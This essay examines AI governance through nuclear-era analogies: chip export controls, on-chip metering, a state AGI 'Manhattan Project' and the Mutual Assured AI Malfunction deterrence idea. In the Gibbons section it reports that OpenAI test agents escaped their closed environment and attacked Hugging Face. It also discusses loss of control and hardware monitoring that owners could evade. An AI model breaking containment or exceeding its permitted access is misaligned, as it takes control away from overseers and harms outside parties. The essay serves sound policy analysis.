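In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, adapted this Atoms for Peace plan in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so he proposed that they form a group with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce risks to public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would coordinate, including through export controls, to prevent non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

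O'Keefe's plan responds to both threats. The first commitment binds the members' own developers, who might cause a collapse, and the third restrains rivals outside the group. But the plan begins without China, and a group of American allies would have to persuade Beijing that the third commitment was about safety. Atoms for Peace is also a mixed precedent for sharing. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

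Al Ramiah and colleagues want a stricter "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone, anywhere, from training a model above a set amount of compute. Their proposal combines limits built into chips, a global registry, and controls on production and export, with the NPT and the IAEA as partial models. The most extreme outcome they fear is a permanent loss of human control. Haydn Belfield, whose work Ansari reviews, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT and sees the American controls as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime.

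### What Washington said it was controlling

The first American rule, released on 7 October 2022, restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, was concerned with "high-end chips used in military applications", according to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

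A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule and extended it to more countries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies both rounds on the grounds that advanced AI models could improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance, and that China wanted them for "its goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". These reasons concern a rival state and don't include terrorism or loss of control.

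Companies complained that the bureau had given them too little notice in 2022. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It also denied that skipping a draft rule broke with past practice, and pointed to a 2018 law that allowed it. In terms of securitisation theory, the bureau invoked a security threat to justify acting quickly but stayed within powers it already had.

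In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued another round of controls, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It extended American control over goods that other countries make with American technology. The official aim was to hold back China's production of advanced chips with military uses, so the controls again addressed a threat from a rival country.

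The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none, and dozens of others, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War. The rule also restricted transfers of the unpublished weights of advanced AI models.

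Three official descriptions of the threat addressed by the Diffusion Rule name different actors, and none mentions loss of control. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced models "out of the hands of malicious actors", a term that could include terrorists. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) referred to "countries of concern". Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quoted Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, referring to "our foreign adversaries".

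Of all the American rules, this one came closest to *Chips for Peace*, because it offered access to chips and models in return for safety and security measures. In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules for chip factories. It justified this by citing uses such as electronic warfare, signals intelligence and facial recognition for human rights abuses, which are again activities of states.

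The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allies. That November, as part of a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. A government would not normally trade a control it considers essential to survival for commercial concessions, so the suspension suggests that the administration saw at least this one as negotiable.

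Its policy on the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, was similar. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. He presented the decision as good for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a "presumption of denial" with "a case-by-case review" for the H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones.

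The conditions, printed in the Federal Register, mostly protect American supply. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, and sales to China must not divert factory capacity from American users. Buyers in China must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so 29,000 H200s would be enough for the training run of 10²⁶ FLOP described above. The cap allows that many to go to China for every 58,000 delivered to American customers.

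### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centres there provided computing power to Chinese firms without moving any chips to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips for such use.

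On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting remote access to US AI chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in, or with owners in, an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

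The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations. That equals about 750 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could match the result in about 14 months.

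To stop companies from splitting a large order, the bureau counts data centres as one if they are linked and share work. The control still applies after chips are delivered, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier counts as knowing about a prohibited use. Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors track the material, whereas the government leaves most of the tracking of chips to sellers and their customers.

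The official reason is again mainly about rival states. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. The bureau lists "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons" among the dangers, along with cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. A terrorist group might want some of these things too, but the bureau mentions neither terrorism nor a system that escapes its developers in its stated purpose.

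The bureau extended its controls on hardware and, at the same time, formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights, which are easier to copy than hardware. In June, however, Washington had restricted access to two finished models by other means.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, unusual wording that WilmerHale's lawyers take as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around him.

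### Leaks in the controls

Huang's resignation followed reports about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that several federal agencies wanted to put on a list of suspected chip smugglers. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May 2026. These suspicions do not show how many chips reached China. In the best-known estimate, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number smuggled there in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips, with a median of 140,000. The median would be enough for almost five simultaneous training runs of the size in the example, but the range is so wide that smuggling could be anything from a minor source of supply to a main one.

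A developer can also avoid some of the need for chips through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It made the claim in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the claim. If the numbers are right, the companies acquired capability in a way that customs checks could not have stopped. However, distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead.

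The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. The open-weight lag is the greater concern for misuse, because export controls on chips do little to stop a small group from running a published model.

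Nobody knows how long China's lag would have been without the controls. Judging the controls by model quality may also understate their effect, because a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. A Chinese laboratory might match an American model within months and still lack the hardware to serve as many users or run as many research tasks.

### Checks built into the chip

Export officers can no longer track a chip after it is sold, and several engineers have proposed that the chip itself provide evidence of where it is or what it is doing. In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms, from ordinary export controls to devices that do not exist yet.

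Location checks are among the more practical ways to enforce export controls on chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 750 km away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly cannot be in China. Onni Aarne and a co-author, whose analysis Ansari relies on, estimate that setting up and running a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term but thinks a tamper-resistant hardware version still needs research. Even a perfect location check would not detect remote access, because a chip rented to a remote user is still where its owner says it is.

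To check how an AI chip is being used, an inspector needs to know what it computes. In one design for on-chip metering, each chip carries thousands of small security circuits with an allowance of operations. When the chip has used up its allowance, the circuits stop it until a regulator issues a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Existing chips have counters that record operations, but their makers designed them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software can access them.

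Nobody had built a working prototype of governance-grade metering when Ansari wrote. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work had begun in April 2026, enough metered chips would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips without meters would still be around, and by then the same result might take far fewer chips.

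Cheaper ways to monitor AI training are available now, but they depend more on cooperation. Software can identify training from patterns of power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy on a research data set, but no one has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Inspectors can also visit data centres. But developers can spread training across several sites, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet connections between continents. These models are small by current standards, but the method weakens any rule that relies on finding one enormous building.

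Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. He recommends chips that reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, since no chip can resist a determined state indefinitely. But the evidence could come too late, because the owner may have finished training and copied the weights before anyone arrives.

### Buying time

The safety argument for export controls is that they slow some competitors and so give the leaders room to be careful. The model by Stafford and colleagues mentioned earlier supports part of this, because it finds competition especially dangerous between closely matched rivals. Fewer developers at the frontier would also mean fewer parties to any later agreement. Ansari adds that the matter is urgent, because hardware controls work only while a few companies make the advanced chips, and he expects that period to end.

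A seven-month lead would help only if the leading companies slowed down enough to use the time for safety, and the American chip rules do not require them to. The January 2026 conditions ensure that American companies get their chips first, and the November rule exempts American-owned recipients in five countries from its new licence requirement. If the danger comes from whoever builds AGI first, a policy that constrains only the followers does not address the most likely source of it.

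Critics have mostly attacked the controls on commercial grounds. The industry group SIIA warned the Biden administration in *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (December 2024) that broad limits would alienate partners and let China gain influence. Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security. Both had sales to protect, but they had a point about substitution. Controls keep foreign competitors out of China's market for advanced chips, which guarantees customers for Chinese manufacturers that could not otherwise compete. Substitution takes time, however. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

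Cutting off nuclear assistance did not stop Britain or China from building a bomb. The United States ended its wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China in 1960, and China tested a bomb four years later. Both countries had strong reasons to want the weapon and had worked on it before they lost their partner's help, so the refusals did not create their programmes, but they did leave the supplier with less influence over them. Export controls did more to discourage countries with weaker motives. China's motive to build advanced AI is strong, so Britain is a closer parallel than those countries.

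The controls may also make a safety agreement harder to reach. A treaty that relies on metered chips would require China to put hardware in its data centres that foreigners could monitor and perhaps switch off. Ansari regards sovereignty as the main objection to remote shutdown and notes proposals to require the consent of several governments. Chinese officials would weigh such an offer after four years in which Washington openly used chip controls to limit China's military power, and they could reasonably suspect that a meter presented as protection for humanity would serve the same purpose.

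## Calls for a Manhattan Project to build AGI first

Besides slowing a rival down with export controls, a government can try to stay ahead by building the technology itself. Americans who want this for AGI usually call for a new Manhattan Project. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before it reached a wider public in June 2024. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

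### From trend lines to a state project

Aschenbrenner argues that the government must take charge because AGI is close, it will decide the balance of power, and the companies building it cannot keep their secrets.

The forecast in *Situational Awareness* extrapolates from OpenAI's earlier models. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute used for training grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were worth about another half:

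0.5 + 0.5 = 1 order of magnitude a year

That is a tenfold increase in effective compute each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He also counts gains from "unhobbling", or removing limits on how a model can use its abilities, for example by giving it tools. He calls AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, after another four years at this rate.

The growth rates are estimates from data, but nobody knows whether 10,000 times more effective compute would take a model from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert. Within two months of the essay's publication, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions up to May 2026 and found those about technology largely on track.

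The claim about power depends on superintelligence following AGI. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that can do AI research to produce it quickly, in what he calls an intelligence explosion. According to the chapter summaries posted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), the winner will gain "a decisive economic and military advantage", and the survival of the free world is at stake. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons.

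If that is right, theft could decide the outcome. Aschenbrenner's worst fear is that China or another adversary steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories to guard their work as closely as the makers of the B-21 stealth bomber guard theirs.

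Aschenbrenner concludes in the chapter *IV. The Project* that "No startup can handle superintelligence" and predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Besides theft, he fears that competition will lead private companies to override safety, and that people could lose control of the resulting AI.

This last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the weakest. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about investment, capability and military importance but denies that a state takeover follows from them. His own standard for security, the B-21 bomber, supports the objection because it is built by a private company, Northrop Grumman, and a government can impose strict secrecy on a contractor without owning it. Aschenbrenner also moves between predicting a state project and recommending one, so evidence that the US government is likely to intervene can look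 like evidence that it should.

### What Washington has ordered

In its annual report of 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The report made 32 recommendations, and MeriTalk reported that the one on AGI was the top one. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which is stricter than most definitions.

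The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign contracts lasting several years with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a DX rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Both measures would speed up private companies' work without nationalising it. The commission named no sum and has no money to spend, so its recommendation was a securitising move addressed to Congress. In a tally, Dubach found neither a state AGI project nor a merger of the laboratories by May 2026.

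The Trump administration adopted the comparison. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original project enriched uranium. His department later posted, as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* recounts, that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, but neither his remark nor the post committed any money.

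President Trump's Executive Order 14363 launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* notes that the order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order told the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, train AI models for science there, and show within 270 days that the platform could work on at least one national research problem. The work depended on funding from Congress. This was an ordinary instruction from a president to a department he already controlled, and it did not direct anyone to build AGI, take over a company or put AI research under wartime secrecy.

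### The project of 1942 to 1945

The US Army took over the work on the atomic bomb in the summer of 1942. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, and at its height it employed roughly 130,000 people. More than 80 per cent of the money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington state, which made the enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, took about 4 per cent.

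The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts that at about $100 billion today, roughly the annual investment then committed to Stargate, a private data-centre venture led by OpenAI. The Army had to build an industry that did not exist, and industrial plant took up most of the wartime budget. In AI, companies already pay for the plant. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, adds that they own most of the intellectual property and employ the main researchers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. In a new Manhattan Project, the government would therefore be less concerned with funding the work than with controlling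 it and keeping it secret.

To keep the original Manhattan Project secret, General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided up the tasks so that most workers knew only their own. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

The Americans began work on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Leó Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make a new type of bomb and that Germany might be working on one. The fear was reasonable given what physicists knew, but Germany never mounted a comparable effort. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the labour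 and materials. The American crash programme began that summer.

Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, seized German physicists' papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was years behind. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project only to deter Hitler, left Los Alamos in December, but almost nobody followed him.

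Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Klare (2025) writes that the leaders of Los Alamos then chose to speed up their work. In July, Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned Truman to use the bomb only if Japan refused to surrender. *Are you really in a race?* points out that the signatories also reminded the government that the project's original purpose was defence against the Nazis. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

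### Secrets and the length of a lead

Szilárd had first tried to keep anyone from building the bomb. In early 1939 he asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing on fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. American journals began withholding papers in 1940. One of the unpublished results showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans rejected graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much the lack of that paper influenced their decision.

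Katja Grace's judgment that the campaign had limited or ambiguous success fits this record. Hatz reports that she thinks it probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. But stopping publication can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be building a bomb.

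By then Soviet intelligence had its own sources. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. Toby Ord bases his warning that developers who put off safety work may run out of time for it on this history. Hatz reports that he expects the key ideas of an AI project to leak at a similar rate even if it were as secure as Los Alamos.

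Spies could do more damage to an AI project than they did to the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who copies model weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The US lead in AI is also shorter than its lead in nuclear weapons was, if Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is right.

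Aschenbrenner would answer that this is why the state must impose much better security than the companies have. *America's Superintelligence Project* also raises alarm about spying but warns that a national project would itself be hard to set up and secure. Secrecy can also undermine safety. Zaidi and Dafoe, two more of the writers Hatz reviews, argue that it can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation and destroy the trust that cooperation requires.

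### Whose survival is at stake

Gideon Futerman published the most developed objection to the essay's view of security in July 2024. In *Against Aschenbrenner* he argues that the essay takes a danger to humanity and makes the nation the thing to be protected. The essay treats a foreign government, more than AGI itself, as the enemy. He counts 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the risk that AGI poses to humanity, while three describe the race with China.

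Word counts can exaggerate how little attention Aschenbrenner gives to the threat of collapse. He devotes a chapter to controlling superintelligence and says there that failure "could easily be catastrophic". Futerman's stronger evidence is the essay's order of priorities. The essay rejects a pause in a few words, although a pause is the obvious measure to consider if the system itself might kill everyone.

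Futerman relies on Nathan Sears's work on why macrosecuritisation fails, but counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. He thinks macrosecuritisation of AGI could also succeed, partly because the leading companies have publicly admitted the danger.

He also argues that the essay's premises undermine its conclusion. If AGI will cost so much that only a state can finish it, then few actors can build it, and by pausing, each would avoid a huge expense as well as give up a prize. And if superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival has a reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner's argument requires China to understand the stakes well enough to join the race without recognizing this reason to attack.

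Futerman may overstate the essay's role in causing the race he fears. Governments have military and commercial reasons to want powerful AI regardless of the essay, and private investment has advanced the technology without the state project he expected it to need. His argument is better as a warning about what a government would do after accepting Aschenbrenner's framing.

Rebecca Gibbons (2026) raises different objections in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, starting with who is in command. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, which already worries many people, but voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company can release a model that later harms millions of people, and answers mainly to investors. Gibbons wants oversight and regulation that apply to every developer. A state project would answer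 part of her complaint by moving the decision from a chief executive to an elected president. But it would also concentrate that decision in one office, and she treats the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons as a warning.

Gibbons also objects on safety grounds that surety looks much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Surety is the Pentagon's term for the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies make their money by distributing models quickly and widely. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, broke out of their closed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. A government could avoid the commercial pressure by not releasing its models, but a secret laboratory would still have to run tests, and the OpenAI agents escaped during a test.

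In discussing the Manhattan Project comparison, Gibbons again cites Einstein, who late in life called signing the 1939 letter his biggest regret. She wants to give the government more time to deal with AI's dangers, whereas a crash programme is meant to build AGI sooner.

### Whether a state would use its lead to slow down

Supporters of a state project, including Aschenbrenner, have a good reply to these critics. Companies in a race cannot easily slow down, because any company that stops loses customers and staff to the others. A government that controlled all the American laboratories could end that competition, protect the weights and then use part of its lead to work on safety. This answers Gibbons's point about time and, if the lead is large enough, Ord's as well.

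The Manhattan Project had the authority that this plan requires, and its scientists once investigated a danger to all life. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that it could not, and the work continued. No comparable calculation can show that an AGI will obey its makers, so the officials running a state project would have to decide how much doubt to accept while worrying about China.

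The Manhattan Project did not slow down when its German rival disappeared, but the United States was still at war with Japan in 1945, and the project's leaders hoped the bomb would end that war. Even without a rival, the builders of AGI would have a reason to stop that those leaders did not have, because AGI might act on its own.

Peacetime is therefore a better test. During its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, on terms that Moscow refused, and kept making bombs. In October 1949, two months after the Soviet test, a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of its members warned that the weapon could threaten humanity. Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. He had the authority and the expert advice to hold back, but the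 loss of the lead made restraint look dangerous.

A large lead did not bring restraint either. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, fewer than the United States, yet the Kennedy administration still planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Futerman cites this "missile gap", along with the continued work on the bomb after Germany fell behind, as evidence that security officials easily believe they are in a race when they are not. To get an AGI project started, a government must persuade itself and the public that national survival depends on speed, and it must then reverse that belief before it can use its lead for safety.

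States can sometimes slow down, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did when they stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from late 1958. But they stopped together, and the United States resumed within weeks of the Soviet Union. This precedent supports seeking an agreement between rivals more than seeking a national lead.

Stopping an AI project would also do more economic damage than stopping the Manhattan Project would have. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, observes that cancelling the bomb would not have caused a stock-market crash. Investors have staked enormous sums on AI, and an administration that took over the laboratories and ordered them to wait would be held responsible for the losses.

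## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the logic of nuclear deterrence

On 5 March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Eight months earlier, Futerman had warned that a nuclear-armed rival might sabotage an American AGI project. The three Americans think the prospect of sabotage can deter states from racing to superintelligence, and they call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

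### Why a rival would not wait

*Superintelligence Strategy* agrees with Aschenbrenner that a state in control of superintelligence could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, and it compares that advantage to the conquistadors' over the Aztecs. If the state loses control, the system may destroy or disempower everyone, including rivals that had no part in building it. A Chinese official therefore has reason to stop an American project whether he expects the superintelligence to obey Washington or nobody. Few other ideas borrowed from nuclear policy respond so directly to both loss of control and the threat from a rival state.

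A small lead could also grow suddenly, as in Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says this explosion would be driven by "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own. People would supervise very little of the work, which raises the risk that they lose control. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state would clearly be justified in disrupting a rival's recursion.

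Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM is the default because states can begin it without a treaty. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and cyber commands already prepare attacks on it. Data centres for leading models cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that most AI laboratories have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. If they are right, any government that starts a race must expect sabotage, even if no state has announced a doctrine.

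The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying and then covertly degrade a training run. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and eventually hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect this default to stay stable on its own. They want states to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. They also want data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and enough inspection for states to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar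 restraint during the Cold War, when they agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their missile defences, which left each open to the other's retaliation.

Deterrence is one of three pillars in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It does little against terrorists, who have no large data centres to lose, so the second pillar is non-proliferation, which includes controls on AI chips and protection of model weights. The third pillar, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes it as making sure that others do not reach superintelligence first. On that reading, competitiveness conflicts with deterrence, because a country that works to stay well ahead creates the gap that gives its rivals a reason to attack.

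### How nuclear deterrence works, and where MAIM departs from it

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to destroy an attacker in return. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider such deterrence central to how the United States and the Soviet Union avoided total war. This capability requires weapons that survive a surprise attack, so both sides dug hardened silos, kept bombers on alert and hid missile submarines at sea. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, set the standard that American forces should still be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing a Soviet attack. His department called this assured destruction. Donald Brennan, a strategist who opposed the policy, added "mutual" to get the acronym MAD.

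Mutual assured destruction tolerates a good deal of doubt. If a first strike would gain *G*, and there is a chance *r* of retaliation that costs *D*, the strike pays only when

*G* > *r* × *D*

When *D* is the loss of a country's main cities, even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation makes the strike a terrible bet. Secure forces also give leaders time to check a warning before they respond. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had been wrong, Soviet submarines could still have retaliated.

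MAIM threatens much less than mutual assured destruction, at least at first, because sabotage puts a project at risk rather than a whole society. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, point out that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. A state threatened with sabotage may as well continue and hope that its project survives.

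MAIM also requires a state to act before its rival's project is complete, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state carries out its threat after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr thinks it reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike was futile. A state that relies on MAIM cannot wait as Petrov's superiors could, because a rival's finished superintelligence might leave it unable to act.

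Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and the missile's path shows where it came from. By contrast, a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside much like one serving customers. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage is also hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear of sabotage can deter a developer whoever the saboteur might be. That is true, but they also want early, mild attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival will miss that warning if it blames the failure on faulty software.

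It is also unclear whether a state would keep its capacity to respond. Submarines preserve the capacity for nuclear retaliation through even the worst attack, but a capacity for sabotage shrinks as the target improves its defences. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon, since a state can keep its command systems off all outside networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to retaliate. In that case, China would have less to fear from an American superintelligence that stayed under control, and less reason to risk a war over it. The argument from rivalry is therefore strongest if nuclear deterrence is about to fail.

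Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful. They write that they introduced the nuclear parallel to explain the idea and base the argument itself on the features of AI. They also set MAIM an easier test than mutual assured destruction, which has had to prevent nuclear war for generations. MAIM would only have to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states could move to a regime they can verify.

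### When an attack pays

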